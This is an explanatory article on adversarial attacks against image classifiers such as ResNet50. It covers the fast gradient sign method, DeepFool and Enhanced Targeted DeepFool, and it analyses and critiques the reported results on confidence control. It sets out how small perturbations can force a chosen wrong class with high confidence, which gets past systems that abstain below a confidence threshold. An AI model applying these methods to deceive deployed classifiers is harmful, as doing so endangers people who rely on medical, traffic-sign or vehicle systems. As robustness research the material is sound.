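# Adversarial perturbations that control a classifier's confidence in a wrong answer

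## What a confidence score is and how a small change to an image moves it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and reports which of a fixed list of classes it shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Along with the class, they report a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people and other programs tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make the network report a wrong class. Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on attacking SpamBayes, an email filter.

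Much of the research on these attacks counts a wrong label as a success regardless of its confidence score. But the score matters too, because it often determines what happens to the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely on its other sensors when its obstacle detector reports low confidence, and a diagnostic network, which should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. An attacker who can attach a high score to a wrong answer can prevent these fallbacks. The same attack can make a system that abstains below a confidence threshold give a wrong answer.

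### One image, from pixels to a score

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet50, a fifty-layer network in which each small group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output from scratch. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

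Suppose the input is a photograph of a goldfish, which is one of the thousand classes. The copy of the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is called *resnet50*. It first resizes the photograph, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and rescales every colour value to lie between 0 and 1. With three colour values per pixel, this makes 150,528 numbers. The software then shifts and stretches these numbers by fixed constants. The network's layers shrink the grid from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7 and increase the number of features computed at each position to 2,048. Averaging each feature over the positions leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole picture.

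The last layer turns the 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, one for each class. A logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + … + e^z(1000))

The class with the largest p is the prediction, and that largest p is the confidence score. The softmax formula does not check whether the prediction is correct, and its thousand outputs sum to one even for a picture that shows none of the thousand classes. Users still commonly accept the score without question. For example, *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), which applies ResNet-50 to pictures of the Andromeda galaxy, describes the softmax output as the model's classification confidence.

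ResNet50 can also refer to more than one set of weights. PyTorch distributes two, each with 25,557,032 parameters. On ImageNet, the older set has a top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the right one) of 76.13 per cent, and the newer set has 80.858 per cent. An attack result for one set may not hold for the other.

### How much margin a given confidence takes

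Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*, a study of how to stop outsiders from copying a classifier through its outputs. Only differences between logits count. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^z(t), for some class t, makes this visible:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + the sum, over every other class j, of e^−(z(t) − z(j)))

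Let t be the target class, the wrong class the attacker wants, and let the logit margin m be t's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If one of those other classes has a logit far above the rest, the formula becomes approximately p = 1/(1 + e^−m). If all 999 other classes have equal logits, it becomes p = 1/(1 + 999e^−m), and the same confidence requires a margin larger by ln 999, about 6.9.

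| Confidence in the target class | Margin needed, one rival | Margin needed, 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 11.5 |

Real images fall between these columns. On a network with a thousand classes, a margin below 2.9 rules out 95 per cent confidence, and a margin of 9.9 guarantees it whatever the other logits are. Once the wrong class is ahead, the attacker needs fairly little extra margin to reach high confidence. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes about 2.3 more units of margin, and so does each further nine, until the computer rounds the score to 100 per cent.

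### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a wrong class the attacker chose in advance, such as great white shark for the goldfish. Controlling confidence makes most sense in a targeted attack, because the attacker is raising one particular logit, but an untargeted attack can also produce a very confident error.

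Wiyatno and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe outputs. White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how fast a logit rises or falls as each pixel value changes. A black-box attacker has to estimate gradients from repeated queries, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one. It often does, and Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that perturbed images carry over between networks with different architectures and training sets.

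The perturbation budget limits how much the image may change, and its size means little unless the norm is stated. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L-infinity budget of 1/255 lets every value move by one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, which stores 256 levels per colour. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.5. With that L2 budget, an attacker could instead move two values from 0 to 1 and leave the others unchanged. Both norms are easy to compute, but neither measures what a person would notice.

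The size of a perturbation budget also depends on the pixel scale. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so its budget of 0.01 is half as large as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose the attacker has the goldfish photograph x and wants a large margin m for great white shark. Write g(i) for the gradient of that margin with respect to the i-th pixel value. For a small change d to the picture, calculus gives the approximation

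m(x + d) ≈ m(x) + g(1)d(1) + … + g(n)d(n)

Under an L-infinity budget ε, each d(i) must lie between −ε and ε, so no single term can contribute more than ε times the absolute value of g(i). The attacker collects exactly that amount by raising the pixel value where the gradient is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. To first order, then, the margin can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. (Under an L2 budget the corresponding limit is the budget times the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the best perturbation changes each value in proportion to its gradient.)

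For example, if n is 150,528, ε is 1/255 and the mean absolute gradient is 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, changing one pixel value adds about 0.00008 to the margin on average. Changing all of them adds 150,528 × 0.02 / 255, or about 11.8. If goldfish started 8 units ahead of great white shark, the shark ends 3.8 units ahead, and its confidence is about 98 per cent if goldfish is the only serious rival.

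*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument for a purely linear model, where the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on the change to each input stays fixed. The same argument explains why ordinary noise is harmless by comparison, since random changes are as likely to lower the margin as to raise it and so mostly cancel. In the example above, if every gradient has size 0.02 and each pixel value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the margin typically shifts by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than under the attack.

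This calculation is approximate for a network like ResNet50. The gradient describes the network at the original picture, and it changes with the picture because units inside the network switch on and off. A third class may also come to score higher than goldfish as the picture changes, and a pixel value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. The true gain may therefore be well below 11.8, or above it.

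### The fast gradient sign method and the panda

The recipe in the last few paragraphs is nearly the same as the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Their version works with the loss J, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier J is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of a given class. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights and adjusts them. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image and adjusts that. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a formula for each goal, where y is the true class and t the target:

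untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of J for y)

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of J for t)

The targeted step widens the gap between the target class and all other classes at once, weighting each of the others by its current probability. When one of them holds almost all the remaining probability, the step reduces to the margin rule. Either way, the method is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

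The best-known demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier older than ResNet50. The network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The gibbon logit must have risen by more than 5.2 relative to the panda logit, since the panda logit was at least 0.3 higher before the change and at least 4.9 lower after it.

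The attack was untargeted, which retellings seldom mention. It moved the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" or for 99.3 per cent confidence. An ordinary image file also could not have stored the perturbation. Goodfellow later explained that he and his colleagues had changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network by too little to alter the 8-bit picture printed in the paper. The example still demonstrates how sensitive the network is, but it is a rather weak model of an attack on a camera or a website, because saving the file would erase the perturbation.

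High-confidence errors also occurred across many images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used the much larger budget of 0.25 and caused one network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15 per cent, with an average probability of 96.6 per cent on the wrong labels. They also trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, and it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the attacked images, with 97.3 per cent confidence.

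The one-step method is exact for logistic regression, a model with just one layer of weights, where it raised the error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The evidence that deep networks behave linearly is more mixed. Goodfellow describes following the logits along a straight line through an image of a car, in the direction of the perturbation, and finding that they behave linearly far from the data. But *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that, on ImageNet, the one-step method gave an error rate of around 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. If the margin rose in proportion to the budget, a budget sixteen times larger should have caused errors on most of the images that were still classified correctly at the smallest one. It seems more likely that the gradient changes along a single long step, which is why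 later attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### Confidence on images that nobody has attacked

Scores on ordinary images are often high or unreliable, so a high score on a wrong answer may not stand out. Reliable scores are calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8, should get about 80 of them right.

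The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences with weights proportional to the size of the groups:

ECE = the sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have confidence near 0.99, of which 95 per cent are right, and the other 400 have confidence near 0.70, of which 70 per cent are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0, or 2.4 per cent. Because the formula takes absolute differences, the ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, the tester has to compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

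Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks then in use were markedly worse calibrated than LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, LeNet had an ECE of 4.85 per cent, while a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53 per cent and an average confidence well above its accuracy. A 50-layer ResNet had 9.19 per cent on photographs of birds, and a 152-layer one had 5.48 per cent on ImageNet. They suggest a possible cause but don't claim to have proved it. Once a network gets almost every training image right, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident in those right answers. Training therefore keeps widening margins after the network has little left to learn about telling the classes apart, and the wide margins also appear on new images, including some that the network gets wrong.

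Confidence scores can be very close to 1. In a July 2026 measurement, Ullah and Khojasteh took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The median top probability was 0.9996. If the network were well calibrated, it would be wrong on at most about one in 2,500 of the images in the more confident half. The median margin between the top class and the runner-up was 8.3, but a tenth of the images had margins of 1.1 or less and another tenth had margins of 17.0 or more. A margin of 8.3 gives a top probability of 0.9998 with one rival and only about 0.95 with 199 equal rivals, so the median figures suggest that typical images are close to the one-rival case.

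These margins also affect how much an attacker must change an image. A slight change is enough to alter the predicted class when the margin is 1.1. When it is 17.0, the attacker must first cancel the whole margin and then build a new one in favour of the target class, which may have started far below the runner-up.

Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that overconfidence depends on the quality of the model and not on the number of classes. This goes further than their evidence, because their three networks differ in architecture, data and training. Training seems to matter a lot. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, noticeably reduced both the calibration error and the overconfidence of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images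 and their labels, had an ECE of 1.92 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, at an accuracy of 65.81 per cent. The same method and architecture gave an ECE of 8.68 per cent on CIFAR-100, so mixup does not produce equally good calibration on every dataset.

An operator can also correct the score after training. In temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, the operator divides every logit by one number T, chosen to fit a set of held-out images. This changes neither the order of the classes nor the accuracy, but a T above 1 lowers the confidence scores. On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 152-layer network from 5.48 to 1.86 per cent.

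None of these repairs was designed to resist an attacker. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images and the later ones come from the same distribution, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when that assumption failed. An image altered to raise one particular logit severely violates the assumption. Temperature scaling does make a given score harder to reach. With T = 2, reaching 95 per cent against one rival takes a margin of 5.9 in the original logits instead of 2.9. But an attacker who has already made the wrong class the top prediction can keep increasing the margin with whatever perturbation budget is left.

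## Setting a minimum confidence: Enhanced Targeted DeepFool on ResNet50

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents an attack for measuring a network's robustness by the size, in the L2 norm, of the smallest change to a picture that changes the network's answer. The attack tries to find that smallest change and stops as soon as the label changes, so its wrong answers usually have low confidence scores.

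Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*, adapted DeepFool so that the attacker can choose the target class and set the minimum confidence in that class that the attack must reach before it stops. They tested their version, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, on ResNet50 and ten other classifiers.

### The step to the nearest boundary

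The decision boundary between two classes is the set of pictures for which the network computes equal logits for both. In a linear classifier this boundary is flat, and the shortest way across it is a straight line at right angles to it. Suppose the original class leads class k by a gap G(k). Let w(k) be the gradient of k's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit, and ‖w(k)‖ its Euclidean length. Moving the picture a distance d in the direction of w(k) closes the gap by d × ‖w(k)‖, so

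distance to the boundary with k = G(k) / ‖w(k)‖

step to that boundary = (G(k) / ‖w(k)‖²) × w(k)

DeepFool computes this distance for every class except the original one and steps to the nearest boundary, which may not be the runner-up's. For example, a class that trails by 4 with a gradient difference of length 1 is at distance 4, while a class that trails by 6 with a gradient difference of length 3 is at distance 2.

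A deep network's boundaries are curved, so the first step may fall short. DeepFool then recomputes the logits and gradients at the new image and steps again, until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the two-class version to Newton's method, which solves an equation by following one tangent after another. In their experiments, DeepFool usually took fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19 per cent of the image's L2 norm. It was 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method, using the smallest perturbation size that fooled the network on 90 per cent of the images.

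The algorithm does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. The shortest path to a boundary must meet it at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports measurements showing that DeepFool's perturbation often does not. The distance DeepFool finds is therefore an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs.

Each DeepFool step is just long enough to make two logits equal, so the attack tends to end with nearly equal confidence in two labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it often converges to a point on the decision boundary, and they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture across. In a preprint of the Enhanced Targeted DeepFool paper, Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) give an example in which DeepFool changed the label of a goose photograph to albatross. The classifier had 48.57 per cent confidence in albatross and 48.51 per cent in goose, a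 logit margin of about 0.001. A system that abstains below 50 per cent confidence would have rejected the answer.

### Choosing the target and adding a floor

DeepFool moves an input toward whichever class is nearest, so the attacker cannot choose the wrong answer. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack programs, lists DeepFool as an attack that cannot be targeted. *Generating Targeted Adversarial Attacks and Assessing their Effectiveness* (2022), a master's thesis, gives person recognition as an example of where an attacker might want a targeted version.

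Labib and colleagues describe two forms of the resulting attack, Targeted DeepFool, neither of which has a setting for confidence. The basic form steps repeatedly towards the boundary between the original class and the target, and stops when the network classifies the image as the target or the perturbation reaches a preset limit. The recursive form restarts from the altered image if the basic form stops making progress.

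Enhanced Targeted DeepFool keeps the fixed target and changes the stopping rule. The attacker supplies a picture, a target class t and a confidence floor, and the program works as follows:

1. It records the class that the network predicts for the unaltered picture. Call this class o.
2. It checks whether the network now predicts t with at least the required confidence. If so, it stops and returns the sum of all the steps so far.
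3. Otherwise it computes the gradients of two logits, those of t and o, at the current picture. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction w.
4. It subtracts o's logit from t's logit to get the gap f.
5. It divides the absolute value of f by ‖w‖ to get the step length.
6. It moves the picture that far in the direction of w and goes back to the check in line 2, up to a maximum number of iterations.

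Lines 3 to 5 are DeepFool's formulas for a single class. DeepFool needs a gradient for every class at every step, while Enhanced Targeted DeepFool needs only two gradients per step. Labib and colleagues describe the saving as a factor equal to the number of classes, which would be a thousand on ImageNet. In practice it may be much smaller. The CleverHans version of DeepFool lets the user limit the number of candidate classes. With ten candidates and three steps, it computes about 33 gradients. Enhanced Targeted DeepFool averages 29 steps on ResNet50, or 58 gradients, although it also solves a harder problem.

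Class o stays the same throughout, even if a third class scores highest along the way, which can waste effort. In the preprint's example, Labib and colleagues got the network to classify the same goose as a mongoose with 95.10 per cent confidence, while its confidence in goose fell to 0.00 per cent. That rounded figure means less than 0.005 per cent, so mongoose must have ended more than 9.8 logits above goose. If goose had been the only rival, a margin of 3.0 would have been enough to reach the same confidence in mongoose. The remaining 4.9 per cent belonged to other classes, which the step formula leaves out. An attack that measured the target's gap to its strongest remaining rival might have found a shorter route.

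The mongoose perturbation was 1.57 per cent, nearly seven times the 0.23 per cent that DeepFool used for the albatross. The target changed from the nearest class to a chosen one, and the confidence rose from 48.57 to 95.10 per cent. The choice of target probably accounts for most of the difference in size, because in the ImageNet experiment below, a minimum confidence of 90 per cent increases the perturbation by only 41 per cent.

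### The linear case

DeepFool's step is poorly suited to reaching high confidence because it aims for the decision boundary. If a linear classifier has two classes and scores the original class 10 higher than the target, the first step closes the gap exactly and puts the picture on the boundary, with 50 per cent confidence in each class. The gap is now zero, so every later step has length zero. The program would run until it reached its iteration limit without raising the target's confidence above 50 per cent.

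The overshoot gets it moving again. Labib and colleagues set it to 0.02 and describe it as a termination criterion that prevents vanishing updates. Suppose the program multiplies the accumulated perturbation by 1.02 each time it updates the picture, as some implementations of DeepFool do. The first update then carries the picture to 1.02 times the distance to the boundary, where the target leads by 0.2. The gap has changed sign, but because of the absolute value in line 5, the step formula uses only its size. The next step therefore continues in the same direction and would double the gap without the overshoot. With the overshoot, the gap grows by a factor of 2.02 at every step.

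| Step | Distance travelled (boundary = 1) | Margin of the target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.020 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 1.040 | 0.40 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 1.082 | 0.82 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 1.165 | 1.65 | 83.9% |
| 5 | 1.333 | 3.33 | 96.5% |

A minimum confidence of 95 per cent requires a margin of 2.94, which the picture reaches at 1.29 times the distance to the boundary. The program checks the confidence only after complete steps, so it stops later, at 1.33 times the distance, with a confidence of 96.5 per cent.

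In the original DeepFool this doubling never happens, because the loop ends when the label changes. The CleverHans implementation adds 0.00001 to the gap so that the step cannot vanish, and applies the overshoot only once, after the loop. With a confidence floor added to that loop, the margin would start at 0.00001 and roughly double at each step. The linear example would need 19 steps to pass 95 per cent, and would stop at about 99.5 per cent. The number of iterations and the final confidence therefore depend on small details of the program as well as on the network.

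The minimum cost of a floor in the linear case is easy to write down. If the original class leads by G and the floor requires a margin m, then

distance needed / distance to the boundary = 1 + m/G

With G = 10, a minimum confidence of 90 per cent requires a perturbation 1.22 times the distance to the boundary, and 99 per cent requires 1.46 times. With G = 20, 95 per cent requires 1.15 times that distance. The extra distance is proportionally smaller when the network was more confident in its original answer, because changing the label already requires a larger perturbation.

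### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Labib and colleagues gave each image a random wrong class as its target, set the minimum confidence at 95 per cent and allowed up to 100 iterations. They tested ResNet50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured the perturbation as the L2 distance between the original and altered images, divided by a maximum L2 distance. They also reported the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

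| Network | Mean confidence | Perturbation | SSIM | Iterations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.97 | 2.14% | 0.99 | 29 | 0.97 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.97 | 2.35% | 0.99 | 38 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 0.97 | 3.37% | 0.98 | 33 | 0.97 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97 | 3.45% | 0.97 | 33 | 0.97 |
| AlexNet | 0.97 | 9.08% | 0.92 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Vision transformer | 0.96 | 11.27% | 0.89 | 67 | 0.89 |

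On ResNet50, the attack took an average of 0.37 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. An attacker with the network's weights can therefore quickly make it give almost any wrong answer with a score high enough to pass a 95 per cent threshold. The 97 per cent success rate is slightly uncertain because Labib and colleagues count an attack as successful if the network reports the target class. It may therefore include some images that reached the target class but ran out of iterations before reaching the minimum confidence.

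The vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to share information among them, needed a perturbation five times as large as ResNet50 did. Labib and colleagues suggest that the patches spread the perturbation out, and that attention and the encoding of patch positions may also help, but they did not test these explanations separately. AlexNet, an early convolutional network without patches or attention, needed nearly as large a perturbation as the transformer, so the transformer's design cannot be the only source of resistance to this attack.

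The average also hides a lot of variation. For five images, Labib and colleagues list the perturbation that each network required:

| Image | ResNet50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14% | 8.40% | 6.43% |
| 63 | 0.86% | 7.93% | 3.60% |
| 328 | 2.84% | 9.67% | 25.95% |
| 1125 | 1.14% | 7.11% | 1.75% |
| 1398 | 1.25% | 5.29% | 15.43% |

The transformer needed a smaller perturbation than AlexNet on three of the five images, and on one of those it needed only slightly more than ResNet50. Its two largest values raise its average to 10.6 per cent. Five images are far too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the transformer is much harder to fool on some images (or for some targets) than on others.

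A large perturbation also doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack may have missed a smaller one. Like DeepFool, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool may not take the shortest route, and it always pushes against the original class instead of the current strongest rival. It averaged 67 iterations with a limit of 100, so some of the failures on the transformer probably reached that limit. A better attack could lower the figure of 11.27 per cent, but the experiment does not show by how much.

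### What a higher floor costs

The most useful experiment for judging the control over confidence varies the floor and keeps the rest of the attack the same. On ImageNet, Labib and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Confidence floor | Mean confidence reached | Perturbation | Iterations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1.44 | 23 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.55 | 24 | 0.99 |
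| 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.73 | 26 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 2.03 | 29 | 0.98 |

The paper doesn't name the network used for the result at a 90 per cent minimum confidence, but it is probably ResNet50. The result took 29 iterations and a perturbation of 2.03, which is close to ResNet50's 29 iterations and 2.14 per cent at a 95 per cent minimum, and none of the other networks fits as well.

Without a minimum confidence, the attack reaches the target class with an average confidence of only 0.35. At that confidence, the second most likely class can have a probability of at most 0.35, which leaves at least 0.30 for the other classes. When the target is chosen at random, the probability often seems to be split among several classes, and a 50 per cent threshold would reject many of these wrong answers.

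Raising the mean confidence from 0.35 to 0.94 took 41 per cent more perturbation and six more iterations. Labib and colleagues call the added perturbation negligible, and by SSIM it is, since the SSIM stays at 0.99 in every row. A 41 per cent increase does matter to an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget, though it is modest for getting past a 90 per cent confidence threshold. Most of the perturbation is needed just to reach the target class.

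The linear formula gives a rough check on these numbers. Against one rival, a confidence of 0.94 requires a margin of about 2.75 logits. If reaching that margin takes 41 per cent more perturbation, the formula implies that the original class started about 7 logits ahead of the target. On the ResNet-50 that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, the median lead over the runner-up alone was 8.3 logits, and a random class is normally well behind the runner-up. High confidence therefore seems to require somewhat more extra perturbation than the formula predicts. Competition from third classes and the curvature of the network are likely reasons, but the comparison mixes averages from different experiments, so it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

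### Skin lesions, satellite pictures and traffic signs

Labib and colleagues repeated both experiments on three specialised datasets. HAM10000 contains 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions, such as moles and melanomas. EuroSAT contains satellite pictures of ten kinds of land cover. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign. Labib and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 on the first two datasets and a smaller network of their own on the traffic signs.

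With the floor at 95 per cent, the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of the skin-lesion pictures, with a mean confidence of 0.97, and on 99 per cent of the traffic signs, with a mean of 0.98. On the satellite pictures it succeeded 92 per cent of the time, with a mean of 0.95. The effect of raising the floor resembles that on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Mean confidence, no floor | Mean confidence, 0.90 floor | Perturbation, no floor | Perturbation, 0.90 floor |
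|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| EuroSAT | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| GTSRB | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.042 | 0.052 |

Raising the minimum confidence increased the perturbation by about a quarter on the skin lesions and traffic signs, and by half on the satellite pictures. The skin-lesion figures are heavily rounded, so the true increase there could be anywhere from about 12 to 40 per cent. The attack also starts from a higher confidence on these datasets than on ImageNet. They have far fewer classes, which leaves fewer classes besides the original and the target to share the probability.

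In their main results, Labib and colleagues report perturbations of 0.01 per cent for HAM10000, 0.02 per cent for EuroSAT and 0.06 per cent for GTSRB at a minimum confidence of 95 per cent. By these figures, the attack on skin lesions would need about two hundred times less change than the attack on ImageNet, both on ResNet50. The similarity scores make this hard to believe. The traffic signs have an SSIM of 0.82 with a reported perturbation of 0.06 per cent, while the ImageNet pictures have an SSIM of 0.99 with 2.14 per cent. Image size and content also affect SSIM, but a perturbation 36 times smaller should not normally do so much more visible damage.

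The three figures are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages. If so, the perturbations are about 1 per cent for the skin lesions, 2 per cent for the satellite pictures and 6 per cent for the traffic signs, in line with ImageNet. The ratios between perturbation sizes at different minimum confidences would not change, but medical pictures would no longer appear extraordinarily easy to attack.

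The EuroSAT figures are also inconsistent. The main experiment, with a minimum confidence of 95 per cent, gives a perturbation of 0.02, while the experiment that varies the minimum gives 0.026 with no minimum and 0.039 with a minimum of 90 per cent. Raising the minimum should not reduce the perturbation needed on the same network and pictures. The success rates also differ (0.92 and 0.98), so either the two runs differed in some unstated way or one of the figures is wrong.

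Even among the figures with a correct per cent sign, comparisons between datasets are risky, because Labib and colleagues don't define the maximum L2 distance. If it is the distance from an all-black to an all-white picture, the 2.14 per cent for ResNet50 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 8.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to moving every pixel value by 5.5 of the 255 grey-level steps. The results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fit this reading badly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed an average perturbation of 20 per cent of the picture's own norm to change LeNet's answer. A typical MNIST digit has a norm of about a third of the black-to-white distance, so this is nearly 7 per cent of the maximum. Enhanced Targeted DeepFool supposedly needed only 1.29 per cent, about a fifth as much, for the harder task of reaching a random target at over 95 per cent confidence. The two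 LeNets were not identical, but this difference suggests that the two papers use different scales.

### A floor instead of an exact setting

In the experiments by Labib and colleagues, the attacker gets at least the chosen confidence in most cases, and often a good deal more. A minimum of 0.50 gave a mean confidence of 0.66, and a minimum of 0.70 gave 0.81. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper, which says the attack can tune the confidence to an arbitrary level of precision. The paper's comparison tables also list confidence as a value the attacker can choose between 0 and 100.

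This follows from the step length. Once the target is ahead, each step roughly doubles the margin, so the last step can take the picture from just under the required margin to about twice it. Against one rival, a floor of 70 per cent can therefore give a final confidence between 70 and about 85 per cent, and a floor of 95 per cent can give one between 95 and 99.7. An attacker who wanted exactly 80 per cent (perhaps because 99 per cent would look suspicious) could shorten the last step by trying points between the last two pictures until the score was right. This would take only a few more passes through the network, but Enhanced Targeted DeepFool doesn't include it.

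The difference between setting a minimum confidence and setting an exact one hardly matters when the attacker only needs to pass a threshold, because a system that accepts answers above 90 per cent accepts 91 and 99 alike. It matters more when a person or another program reads the score itself, since a minimum gives the attacker no control over how far above it the score ends up.

Labib and colleagues also present their method as, to their knowledge, the first perturbation technique that lets the attacker specify a measure such as the confidence score. Their comparison of attacks lists the Carlini and Wagner attack as having no confidence tuning, but that attack already offered control over confidence through a parameter, kappa, which sets the logit margin the attack must reach. The narrower contribution of Enhanced Targeted DeepFool is that the attacker sets the minimum confidence directly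 as a softmax score, which the program checks at every iteration.

The claim that Enhanced Targeted DeepFool consistently outperforms other attacks is also too strong. The figures for the other attacks were copied from the original papers, most of which report neither the confidence nor a comparable perturbation. Where success rates are available, Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches 100 per cent on Inception-v3, compared with 97 or 98 per cent for Enhanced Targeted DeepFool. The comparison of confidence with the fast gradient sign method uses a single photograph of an ostrich. The targeted version of that method made ResNet50 classify the photograph as a jigsaw puzzle with a confidence of 0.35. Enhanced Targeted DeepFool reached 0.98 for the same label, but the older method was not set to reach a high confidence.

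The comparison with Targeted DeepFool is better founded, although Labib and colleagues overstate it in one place. On CIFAR-10 they compare Targeted DeepFool's 77 per cent success and 11 per cent perturbation with their own 94 per cent and 3.04 per cent. The 3.04 per cent is their result for GoogLeNet, but Targeted DeepFool was tested on a different kind of network, for which their own perturbation was 6.91 per cent. This is still an improvement in both success and perturbation, provided the two papers measure perturbation in the same way.

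### Networks with a defence

None of the networks in these experiments had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed to fool it. The only defence that Labib and colleagues tested was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one. The attack still had a success rate of 96 per cent on MNIST and 94 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a mean confidence of 0.99 on both. On CIFAR-10 it needed a larger perturbation against the distilled network (6.91 per cent) than against the three undefended ones (1.66 to 3.76 per cent), but on MNIST it needed the same perturbation as against LeNet. (The paper gives the accuracy of the distilled networks as 79.14 per cent on MNIST and 99.17 per cent on CIFAR-10, but these figures are almost certainly swapped, as MNIST is much the easier dataset.) Distillation was a weak defence to choose,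 because the paper's own comparison table shows that the Carlini and Wagner attack had already succeeded on every image against such networks.

Labib and colleagues hope that training on their images will make classifiers more robust, but they did not test this. An experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. They trained several small networks for five more rounds on DeepFool's images, which increased the perturbation needed to fool the MNIST networks by 50 per cent and a CIFAR-10 network by about 40 per cent. But when they made the perturbations two or three times as long, training on the images made a network less robust. They argue that a long enough perturbation changes what the picture shows, so that a handwritten 1 starts to look like a 7 and training teaches the network the wrong label.

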